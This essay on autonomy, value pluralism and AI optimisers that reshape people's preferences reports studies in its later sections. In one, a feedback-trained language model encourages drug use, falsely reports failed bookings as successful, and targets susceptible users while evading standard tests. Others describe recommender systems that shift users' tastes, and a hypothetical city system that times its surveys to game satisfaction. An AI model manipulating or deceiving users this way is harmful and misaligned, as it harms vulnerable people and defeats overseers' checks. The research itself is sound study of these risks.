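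Some disability scholars would go further and reject Groll's treatment of Carl. As Barclay reports, they argue that much of the incapacity attributed to people with cognitive disabilities comes from a lack of suitable support, and that nearly everyone could decide for themselves if they had it. Under *supported decision-making*, supporters explain the options and help the person express a choice, which then settles the matter. Under *surrogate decision-making*, a guardian decides, even if the law requires the guardian to find out what the person wants. A law in Victoria, Australia, for example, requires guardians to give effect to the person's will and preferences unless this would cause serious harm.

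Barclay herself thinks that letting a surrogate decide can sometimes show more respect. If a woman has profound intellectual disabilities, her helpers may read a decision about a complicated matter into a gesture or a sound. Barclay argues that calling this her own decision can imply that her inner life is no richer than the choices others can read from her behaviour. AI systems could extend support by explaining a medical form in simple words or giving someone more time to answer. But the same system could easily invent a decision and attribute it to the person, so it would be worth keeping a record of what the person actually communicated.

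### Decisions that bind everyone

Most public decisions do not belong to any one person. A school can open at only one time, for example, and if one family's refusal settled the matter, that family would be choosing the time for everyone else. Respect for autonomy in such cases therefore cannot mean that each person gets their way, and its defenders must explain what it requires instead.

In a 2012 paper, Groll compares two employers. Eleanor surveys her staff about banning trans fats from the company cafeteria. They all oppose the ban, though without especially good reasons, and she imposes it for their own good. Zella's employees ask her for the same ban, and she agrees because she thinks it would be good for them. Groll thinks that Eleanor acts wrongly and that Zella does not. The difference is that Eleanor acts partly because she expects her staff to use their judgment badly.

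The reason for a policy therefore matters as well as its content. A city is in Eleanor's position if it taxes soda to correct buyers' internalities, but not if it does so only to recover the health costs that drinkers pass on to others. Barclay quotes a similar complaint by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects to certain philosophers' reasons for compulsory social insurance because giving them amounts to telling citizens that they are too stupid to run their own lives.

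Groll's test leaves a large gap, however. He thinks Eleanor could permissibly ban trans fats to cut costs, because she would then not be acting for her employees' good. An optimiser that a city has told to raise output never acts for anyone's good, so it could ignore every objection without being paternalistic. An official could also pass the test by reporting a saving and keeping quiet about her opinion of the public. Objections to paternalism need to be combined with Kant's and Nozick's limits, which protect people from being used for others' benefit.

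In *Autonomy as Non-Alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), David Enoch distinguishes *sovereignty*, having the final say, from *non-alienation*, living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. A single resident cannot have sovereignty over a shared decision such as a city's timetable. But a timetable that lets an observant Jewish family get home before the Sabbath begins on Friday fits that family's commitments better than one that doesn't, whoever chose it. Non-alienation comes in degrees, so an optimiser can reasonably include it as a term in its objective. Sovereignty is more naturally a constraint, because serving people's values well does not make up for taking a decision that was theirs.

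A fair procedure can settle a shared question, although no individual's will can. Suppose residents vote 52% to 48% to keep a village school open, and a program predicts, perhaps correctly, that better-informed voters would have closed it. The prediction is a reason to close the school if the program treats the vote as survey data. If it treats the vote as a decision, it should publish the prediction before the next vote and, in the meantime, run the school as cheaply as it can.

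The 48% who lose a vote have had a say but don't get what they wanted, so respecting them requires more than counting votes. Matters that belong to each person should not be put to a vote, for the reason Sen gave about reading. Where an exemption would place little burden on others, the losing side should have one, just as Eleanor's staff could still bring their own lunch. People can authorise only what they know about, so a vote on Boston's finished timetable would have given the people who designed it authority that the survey could not.

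## The case that values cannot be put on one scale

If residents have the authority to keep their village school open, their vote settles what the district should do. An adviser might still ask whether they chose well, and try to answer by adding up everything at stake, including village life, the children's education and money. Value pluralists doubt that such a total exists, because they think some goods differ too much in kind to be measured in a common unit. If they are right, any total a program produces depends on an assumed unit.

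### Several values and no common currency

The best-known statement of this view is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin thought that there are many basic human values and that they really conflict, so a society may lose something of great worth even when it chooses sensibly. He was attacking the old belief that every genuine question about how to live has one true answer, and that all the true answers fit together. If that belief were right, a clash between liberty and equality would show that somebody had misunderstood one of them.

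Bernard Williams, a philosopher who shared much of Berlin's outlook, made the claim more precise in his essay *Conflicts of Values*. Pluralists deny that a single scale can resolve every conflict between values, but they can still hold that reason resolves some. A doctor who misses her friend's wedding to treat an injured child has probably done the right thing, though nobody could measure the wedding and the child's injury in the same units. Williams also thought that a consideration can keep some force even when another takes priority, so the doctor still owes her friend an apology.

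That sense of loss is, by itself, weak evidence that values cannot be put on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites James Griffin's point that people can miss something irreplaceable even when they have no doubt about what they prefer. Someone who happily takes two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

Raz offered a more telling example in *The Morality of Freedom*. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz claimed that people who see such companionship as exchangeable for money are not capable of it, so pricing it misdescribes it. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since he thought a person who took the money need not be acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability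 depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That dependence seems tolerable for anyone designing a public service, because the residents do take part in marriage and friendship as their society understands them.

Pluralism holds that each of the competing options is valuable, and that a person does not make an option valuable by choosing it. The Mises Review, discussing John Gray's book on Berlin, quotes Gray's name for this position, "objective pluralism". It is easily confused with relativism, the view that things are valuable only from some person's or culture's standpoint.

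Pluralists claim more than that people disagree. Engineers may disagree about how many deaths a new crossing would prevent, even though that question has one answer on one scale. A woman living alone could also be torn between finishing her novel and learning to sail, even though nobody disagrees with her.

### Why neither of two options need be better

Two values can differ in kind and still allow a clear ranking, as the doctor's choice shows. Pluralists who think some options have no ranking therefore need a further argument. Raz used one, with the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Chang (2002) calls it the *small-improvement argument* in *The Possibility of Parity*.

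A town owns an empty building that could become a music school or a sports hall. The councillors study both plans and judge that neither is better. A donor then offers £1,000 worth of lockers for the sports hall, which slightly improves that plan. If the two plans had been equally good, the lockers would now make the sports hall the right choice. But the councillors may reasonably feel as torn as before. In that case, neither of the original plans was better than the other, and they were not equally good either.

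The same steps show why a single score cannot represent their judgment. If u is the score,

u(hall) = u(school) and u(hall with lockers) > u(hall)

together imply that u(hall with lockers) > u(school), which the councillors deny. Giving the two original plans different scores would contradict them sooner.

One objection is that the councillors don't know which plan is better. Chang replies with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. A woman tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has both drinks in front of her and is the authority on how they taste to her, so it is hard to say what fact she has missed. The reply is less conclusive for careers and buildings, where people can be wrong about how things will turn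 out.

John Broome and others compare such cases to baldness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even once their hairs are counted. "Better" may have borderline cases too, so that it is neither true nor false that the sports hall is better. Critics have found counterexamples to the principle behind Broome's main argument, but the vagueness view has other support, including its simplicity. A town need not settle this dispute before it acts, because even if the exchange rate between music and sport is only vague, a program that sets it at 1.37 is more precise than the values allow.

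Chang herself thinks the two plans may be *on a par*, a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equally good. She argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a long line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo and ending with a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi, in which each is very slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one tiny change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

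This has the same form as the argument that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because adding one hair to a bald man never stops him being bald. Chang thinks she can answer that worry, though many philosophers remain unconvinced. She holds that a choice can be rationally justified only if the options are comparable, so parity would make it possible to justify many hard choices.

Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no scheme can capture parity by giving each option a range of scores and treating overlapping ranges as a draw. In a simple version, engineers might score the music school between 4 and 8 and the sports hall between 5 and 9. This version fails the locker test. Adding lockers might move the sports hall's range to between 5.1 and 9.1, which overlaps its old range, so the program would count the hall with lockers and the hall without them as a draw, even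 though the lockers are an improvement.

### What "inefficient" reports

The town chooses the music school. An official then calculates that the sports hall would have served 30% more visitors for the same money. If her figure is correct, the residents who wanted the music school have made the town somewhat less productively efficient.

Chang holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the *covering consideration*. Mozart, for example, cannot simply be better than Michelangelo. When the official calls the residents' preference inefficient, she means that it brings in fewer visitors per pound, which is her covering consideration. To judge against the preference, she would also have to compare visitor numbers with whatever the music school offers, and a pluralist doubts that there is always a fact about how such things compare.

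The loss is still real. If the town could serve 30% more visitors without giving up anything the music school provides, refusing to do so would be wasteful by anyone's standard. Pluralists can therefore agree with an efficiency expert about a lot. They disagree when using fewer resources also means losing something those resources provided.

Raz's example of a married couple suggests why money is an unsatisfying common unit for values. An economist may propose it because the Kaldor–Hicks test compares everything by what people would pay or accept. But someone who refuses to name a price for a month away from home will appear in the data either as a missing answer, which leaves out his marriage, or as an infinite price, which implies that he would let a city go bankrupt before he would go.

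### Choosing when no option is best

If some options have no ranking, an optimiser may be unable to find a best one. That need not stop it. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes two things that people might ask it to find:

x is *optimal* if x is at least as good as every available option

x is *maximal* if no available option is better than x

An option is maximal if no other option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other option. When every pair of options can be ranked, any maximal option is also optimal. But if the music school and the sports hall cannot be ranked against each other, both can be maximal although neither is optimal.

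Sen stresses that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. The standard illustration is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. Both haystacks were maximal, meaning that no available option was judged better than either, and starving was worse than both. *Reason and Justice*, a later lecture by Sen, argues that reasoning can properly end with a maximal option, so a decision need not wait for proof that one option is best.

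An optimiser can apply this by keeping a separate score for each value and discarding an option only when another option beats it. In a hypothetical example, a town deciding how often to hold a market in its main square scores each option from 0 to 10 for trade and for quiet.

| Market | Trade | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 10 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 10 |
| Mornings only | 4 | 4 |
| Evenings only | 3 | 3 |

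The program drops the evenings-only option because the mornings-only option does better on both values. No option dominates any of the remaining three, so the program returns all three and leaves the choice to the town.

A weighted sum, by contrast, never selects the morning market, even though no other option dominates it. If trade has weight w, between 0 and 1, and quiet has weight 1 − w, the daily market scores 10w and having no market scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the morning market scores 4 whatever w is.

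An official who tried every weight would see the result jump from no market to a market every day. She might conclude that the town has no workable compromise, but her formula could not have selected one. If mornings only scored 6 on each value, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum never selects a compromise that falls below the straight line between the extremes, and mornings only falls below it because the stallholders must set up and clear away for only half a day's trade. Boston's formula was also a weighted sum, so changing its weights could never have revealed every timetable worth considering.

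This result counts against weighted sums, but it does not show that values lack a common scale. Someone who believes in a common scale can say that the first few points of quiet matter more than the last few, and replace each score with its square root. With equal weights, the mornings-only option then scores 2 and each extreme scores about 1.6. Ranking options by their lowest score would also select the mornings-only option. But the original scores don't require either rule, so whoever adopts one has made a further judgment about how trade and quiet compare.

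But a list of every unbeaten plan can become very long. If a program scored 1,000 plans at random on two independent values, about 7 would be unbeaten on average, compared with about 29 for three values and about 157 for five. Even more plans are unbeaten when the values conflict, as trade and quiet do. Someone then has to shorten the list, and that person holds much of the power that came from setting the weights.

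Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour representations of this kind for AI systems, such as *vector-valued rewards*, which keep a separate score for each value, whereas ordinary training adds everything into one number. They also cite experiments showing that some people's preferences are incomplete. A system that filled the gaps with its own ranking would reliably steer people towards one option even though they had not yet formed a preference for it.

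### Budgets and traders

Sceptics reply that governments cannot avoid putting values on one scale. If a council spends £2 million on a museum when the same money would have prevented one death at a dangerous junction, it has traded one against the other. Even if the council denies that it put a price on a life, anyone can calculate one from the figures.

The division shows what the council gave up, but not what made the choice right. A woman who chooses a career in law over one as a clarinettist has given up the clarinet, but it does not follow that law was the better career. Another council could have chosen the junction without making a mistake, and so could the same council next year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people usually accept trade-offs within a particular task and context, even if they would refuse to fix one rate of exchange for their whole lives. A hospital pharmacist can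 compare two drugs by cost and recovery time without deciding what music is worth.

The sceptic has a good point about consistency within a single value. If the transport department spends £1 million for each life it saves, and the health department could save a life for £200,000, moving £1 million from transport to health would save five lives instead of one. Unless the programmes differ in some other way that matters, a pluralist has no reason to object to the transfer, because the money is meant to save lives in both cases.

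A second challenge is that an agent whose ranking has gaps can be exploited. Suppose a program that manages the town's property holds the music school and accepts a swap for the sports hall, since it ranks neither above the other. A trader then offers it the music school, minus £1,000 worth of instruments, for the sports hall. The program ranks neither of these above the other, so it accepts again. It now has a worse version of what it started with, although it never accepted an option it ranked below the one it gave up. If it then pays a small fee to recover the missing instruments, the trader can start again. Johan Gustafsson uses this kind of argument, known as a *money pump*, to defend the claim that rational agents must have complete preferences.

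As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, Elliott Thornley answered that the program needs only one extra rule, which is never to accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The program turned down the full music school when it took the sports hall, so it must now refuse the school with fewer instruments. Petersen formalised this rule and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

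A drawback of the rule is that it makes past offers relevant to present choices. Two programs facing the same offer may have to choose differently because their histories differ, which Gustafsson's principles forbid. That seems less troubling for a public body than for a gambler, since a council keeps minutes and people expect it to remember its decisions. Broome is less strict, and thinks a person may change her mind and end up worse off without being irrational, provided she disowns her earlier choice. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options on a par can itself create a reason to stick with it.

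None of these replies solves the problem that risk raises. Caspar Hare devised a case that can be applied to the empty building. The council must choose between two plans before it knows which of two equally likely grants will arrive.

| | First grant arrives | Second grant arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Music school plus £1,000 | Sports hall plus £1,000 |
| Plan Y | Sports hall | Music school |

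Whichever grant arrives, neither plan gives a better result, because an extra £1,000 does not settle the choice between music and sport. Yet Plan X offers the same even chance of each building as Plan Y, plus £1,000, so Hare argues that the council should choose X. His argument is hard to resist, but a program that compared the plans one grant at a time would list both as unbeaten. Designers therefore have to decide how to treat risk before they can say which options are unbeaten.

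### Whether pluralism supports liberty

Berlin's readers often thought he had derived liberalism from pluralism. On this reading, he argued that if no single ranking of values is correct, governments should let people rank values for themselves.

In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), the political theorist George Crowder argued that this does not follow. Liberty is itself one of the plural values. If it has no correct exchange rate with order, tradition or equality, a government that sacrifices liberty for order has made a choice that pluralism allows. A pluralist who objects must add that choosing for oneself is especially important, and the objection then depends on that added premise.

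Berlin and Williams replied together that Crowder had confused two claims. Pluralists say that no general rule ranks liberty against order, not that reason can never settle a particular case. Reason could settle the case of the doctor and the wedding, and there may be excellent reasons to put liberty first in a given society at a given time. This answers the charge that pluralists can only choose blindly, but it does not show that pluralism itself favours liberty. Berlin told an interviewer that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism but saw no logical connection between them.

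John Gray concluded, more unsettlingly, that if pluralism is true, liberal societies are one worthwhile form of life among several, and some decent societies may reasonably give liberty a smaller place. William Galston, in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), tried to restore the link between pluralism and liberalism by starting from coercion. Officials who force people into one way of life usually claim that it is the best one, and pluralists deny that any way of life is best for everybody. Galston also relied on a presumption that people should be free to live by their own sense of what gives life meaning. Crowder later came to think that pluralism supports liberalism after all, because a society that takes many values seriously has reason to make room for different ways of living.

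Galston's argument is the most useful here, though it proves less than he wanted. It rebuts an official or AI system that overrides all objectors because it claims to have found the one best arrangement. But an official could admit that several arrangements are equally defensible and still impose one of them to keep the peace. Likewise, in the market example, the unbeaten list contains three options, and the scores don't determine whether the program, the mayor or the residents should pick one. Justifying a choice by the residents, perhaps through a vote, requires the case for autonomy as well as the case for pluralism.

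### Plural values in AI systems

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, combines the two. He criticises computer scientists and economists who treat ethics as a problem of prediction and optimisation, and gives Stuart Russell's reliance on preferences as an example. His alternative has three parts: a plurality of values, attention to procedures as well as outcomes, and participation. He argues that the incommensurability of values casts doubt on any function meant to pick the single best option. When several options are eligible, he thinks there is good reason to let people choose, because choosing develops their tastes and characters.

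Tasioulas's point about procedures doesn't depend on incommensurability. For a cancer diagnosis, patients mostly want the right answer and may not care whether a doctor or a machine produced it. For a prison sentence, he thinks it matters that a fellow citizen makes the decision and can answer for it, even if a machine would be less biased. Participation matters to him because he thinks living well is largely a matter of doing worthwhile things, as Nozick's experience machine also suggests.

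Tasioulas also questions the campaign to remove "noise", meaning unwanted variation in how people judge similar cases. Bail decisions involve more than predicting who will abscond. A judge may also consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused. If there are several reasonable ways to balance these factors, some apparent noise is only judges choosing different acceptable answers. He concedes that this conflicts with treating like cases alike. A man held in custody has a complaint if his neighbour was released on the same facts, even if both decisions were reasonable, so the freedom to pick any option that has no better alternative suits a person choosing a career more than it suits a court.

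AI developers more often use "pluralism" to mean serving people who differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to do it. When a user asks whether to move an elderly father into a care home, an *Overton* pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable.) A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective the user selects, such as that of a particular religion. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Sorensen and colleagues reported evidence that standard alignment training may make models worse at the third.

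In 2025 Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variation in their preferences than in the responses of 21 language models, which suggests that variety is still a weakness of these models. The finding concerns disagreement between people, which is only part of what Berlin had in mind. A distributional model could reproduce a town's opinions perfectly and still treat each opinion as one number on one scale. The Overton model comes closest to a pluralist adviser, provided it also explains what people would give up by following each answer.

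In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want systems to represent values in a richer form than preference rankings or written principles. They describe how a platform measures a person's wish for meaningful connection as "daily active users", which is then converted into advertising figures and finally into quarterly revenue. Each measure drops more of what the person cared about. Preference rankings don't prevent this because they leave out people's reasons. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't prevent it either, because they can be read in too many ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, giving the answers, refusing and teaching the material could all count as help.

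Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which state what form a value must take and how it relates to other values. One rule might require a value to be part of living well, not just a means to something else, so friendship would qualify and acquiring wealth would not. Kazeev and Phan's floor limits what a system may do, whereas these models limit what it may count as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare the models to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. The comparison is a little generous, since some people treat wealth as an end, and the rule would exclude their view before anyone has argued against it.

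The most developed example is *Moral Graph Elicitation*, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues designed. In interviews with a language model, people describe what they would pay attention to in deciding, for example, how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to talk about helping her consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation, and a program combines these judgments into a graph that it can use to identify the wisest values.

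In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging, but it shows that people found the exercise acceptable, and a fair process can still misrepresent what they care about. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and ask whether this method can work for larger and more varied populations. The graph also depends on people being able to judge which of two values is wiser in a given case. Williams would have accepted that they often can. But if two values are on a par, sincere participants will split between them, and an algorithm that always picks a winner will produce a ranking that the participants never reached.

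## Whether an optimiser would change preferences instead of serving them

A system that ranks two values its users left tied could also persuade them to agree with its ranking. Boston's program had no contact with parents, but many newer AI systems talk to the people they serve. Whether such a system has an incentive to change what they want depends largely on when it measures their satisfaction.

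### Why changing a wish can cost less than meeting it

Suppose the residents of a town want an evening bus. Running it would cost 10, and they would value it at 12, compared with 0 for evenings without a bus. A campaign about the pleasures of staying in would cost 2, and after it the residents would value their evenings at home at 12. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the system does | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by final preferences |
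|---|---|---|
| Runs the bus | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Runs the campaign | 0 − 2 = −2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |

The bus scores 2 and the campaign −2 by the residents' initial preferences. By their final preferences, the campaign scores 10 and the bus 2, and the residents would sincerely report that they were happy. The campaign would beat the bus even if it worked less well, as long as people came to value an evening at home at more than 4, a third of what they would have got from the bus.

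An optimiser has an incentive to change preferences when its actions can affect what people want, its score uses what they want afterwards, and it searches among actions that include persuasion. This incentive arises even if nobody writes persuasion into the objective or wishes the residents harm. Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should realise human preferences does not prevent it, because the principle does not specify whether those are the preferences people have before or after the machine acts. Russell has since co-written two studies of the problem.

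### Eight ways of keeping score

In one of these studies, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight standards for judging a system that can affect what people want. Their model gives each action a value

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here a is the action, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and θ is the state of mind of the person judging, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Most AI training assumes a single, fixed θ. In this model an action can change θ as well as the situation, so designers have to choose which θ to judge by.

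In their main example, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His reaction to the first exposure counts as −100 and his reaction to each later one as +100. The total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

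Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model with two states of mind and a one-way switch between them. If the person's average score after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch, because the loss from converting someone happens once while the gain continues at every later step.

| Standard | Who judges the system's actions | How it fails |
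|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if it plans one step ahead |
| Initial | The person at the start | Holds people to views they might outgrow, and can make them miserable later |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still allows some harmful influence |
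| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Usually permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, with the future ignored | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged | One state of mind that designers have picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

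The failure of the myopic standard shows that shorter planning is not a general solution. Clickbait raises engagement today but erodes trust in later recommendations, so only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. But longer planning also gives a system time to benefit from changing its users' preferences.

In the bus example, unambiguous desirability rules out both the campaign and the bus, even though it looks like the safest standard because no version of the person could object to the result. It rules out the campaign because the residents' initial preferences score it at −2. It rules out the bus because residents who had been through the campaign would get 12 from an evening at home without spending anything, so they would regard spending 10 on a bus as a waste. The standard gives these hypothetical residents a veto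 because the campaign could produce them, so the town gets no bus even if nobody ever runs the campaign.

Carroll and colleagues also found that the numbers alone are not enough to determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems harmless or even welcome. If Bob dreads his first piano lesson and comes to love playing, his scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy case.

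These examples are deliberately small, and they concern one person whose preferences the system knows perfectly. They prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one could extend the model to the changing, combined preferences of a whole society, but they have not done so. In a society, an optimiser could also leave most people alone and change the preferences of only those whose wishes reduce efficiency the most.

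### A recommender that moves its users

In an earlier simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender would learn such a strategy on its own. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle. Users began with tastes near 130°. Those with tastes near 80°, and especially near 270°, chose more predictably, so the recommender could please them more reliably. Users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

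One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next step, and another over a longer period. The long-range system drew users away from their original tastes and towards similar ones. The short-range system also changed its users' tastes, but less. The long-range system scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-range system. Judged by the users' initial tastes, however, the long-range system's recommendations scored −0.08 and the short-range system's scored 1.99. The order reverses, as it does for the bus and the campaign.

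The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover the incentive without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't show that real tastes change this way, since the users followed a formula, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where the incentive would appear. A wish to keep a village school is also more deeply rooted than a taste for one kind of video, and may be much harder to change.

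### Language models that learn to please

Language models have more ways to influence people than recommender systems do, because they can write any text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In some conversations a user tempted by drugs talked to a therapy chatbot, and in others a traveller asked for a booking that was going to fail.

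Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use among users who rated such answers highly and telling travellers that failed bookings had succeeded. In another setting, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to try it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while still treating the other 98% properly. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. In a city of 500,000 people, 2% is 10,000, and nobody could tell from an average satisfaction score what was happening to them.

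When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the finding is a reason to distrust a system's statement that overriding someone's preference is for their own good.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The models are also small and old by today's standards. In most scenarios the model exploited a wish that the user already had, and only the undecided users came to want something new. The study is therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but much weaker evidence about whether a system could change what a population wants.

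### Arguments with real people

Experiments show that language models can change people's opinions, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

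The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

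When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation decision had disappeared after about four and a half months.

In the bus example, if the campaign kept only a seventh of its effect, residents would value their evenings at home at about 1.7 by the following year, and the campaign would score about −0.3 against the bus's 2. Surveying residents then would remove the incentive to run the campaign. But a system that chose its own survey dates could ask them the day after the campaign. It could also repeat the campaign each year, which at 2 a time would still be much cheaper than the bus.

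Nobody yet knows whether such repetition would keep working. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed a policy for about 14 minutes, whereas a system that ran a city could talk to residents for years. But residents would also hear from neighbours, newspapers and rival systems. Persuading people to agree with a policy is also different from changing how they want to spend their evenings.

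A city's system might also have a lot of information about each resident, but the evidence on whether this would make it more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and a larger one in which personalisation produced only small gains and factual detail produced much larger ones.

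### What happens in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week of December 2025. A Claude model classified the conversations for three risks, so that the researchers did not have to read them. The risks were that a user would come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their values.

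Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of some kind were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Actual harm was rarer than severe risk. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

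The outcome closest to a change of preference is an actual distortion of a user's value judgments, and the classifier found no cases of it. But the method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation, so it would miss anyone whose values had shifted so completely that they saw nothing to regret.

Users also gave the riskier conversations higher approval ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues point out that this might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, not just a momentary weakness. Either way, a developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the riskier answers, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users.

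Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the data cover only its own product. The people in the study also started the conversations themselves, often to ask the assistant for a verdict on a partner or a quarrel. A system charged with protecting a city's budget would start conversations itself, and their outcomes would affect how well it met that goal.

### Teachers, doctors and manipulators

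A ban on all influence over preferences would also ban schools. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists institutions that shape preferences on purpose, including public-health work against smoking and moral education, which Aristotle thought should train desire through habit. According to the paper, people in such fields regard this as a necessary response to distorted preferences. But a manipulator can also claim that his victim's preferences were distorted, so this defence needs a test that distinguishes correction from manipulation.

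One possible test is whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand. Helping a smoker who asks to quit passes this test. But people can also agree to changes that ruin their lives. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he then hates his life, although his earlier self approved every step. The test can also rule out changes that would help, because someone who is already a conspiracy theorist would refuse any influence that might change his mind.

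Judging a change in people's preferences by asking them afterwards takes account of Bob's gratitude for having left his conspiracy theories behind, but it also excuses any manipulation that succeeds in winning their approval. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries makes her more satisfied than nagging her does. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely approving of the assistant, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

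A more promising test is how the change came about. A teacher gives reasons that the pupil can examine and reject, while a con artist relies on the victim not noticing what is going on. Edelman and colleagues point out that a system that stores only preference rankings would record a society's rejection of slavery as one more shift in taste, not as progress.

The persuasion experiments show how a change can pass this test and still be objectionable. Participants felt they had learned something from the AI, and they felt this just as strongly when its claims were inaccurate. Their sense of having been lied to was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. People's approval of the process is therefore weak evidence that it was honest.

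An independent checker could remove the false claims, but the town's system could still make 37 true claims in each conversation, all in favour of staying in. Each conversation would look like honest argument, even though the system had picked its conclusion because staying in was cheaper than a bus. The test is also too strict in some cases, since parents teach toddlers to share and brush their teeth long before the children can assess the reasons.

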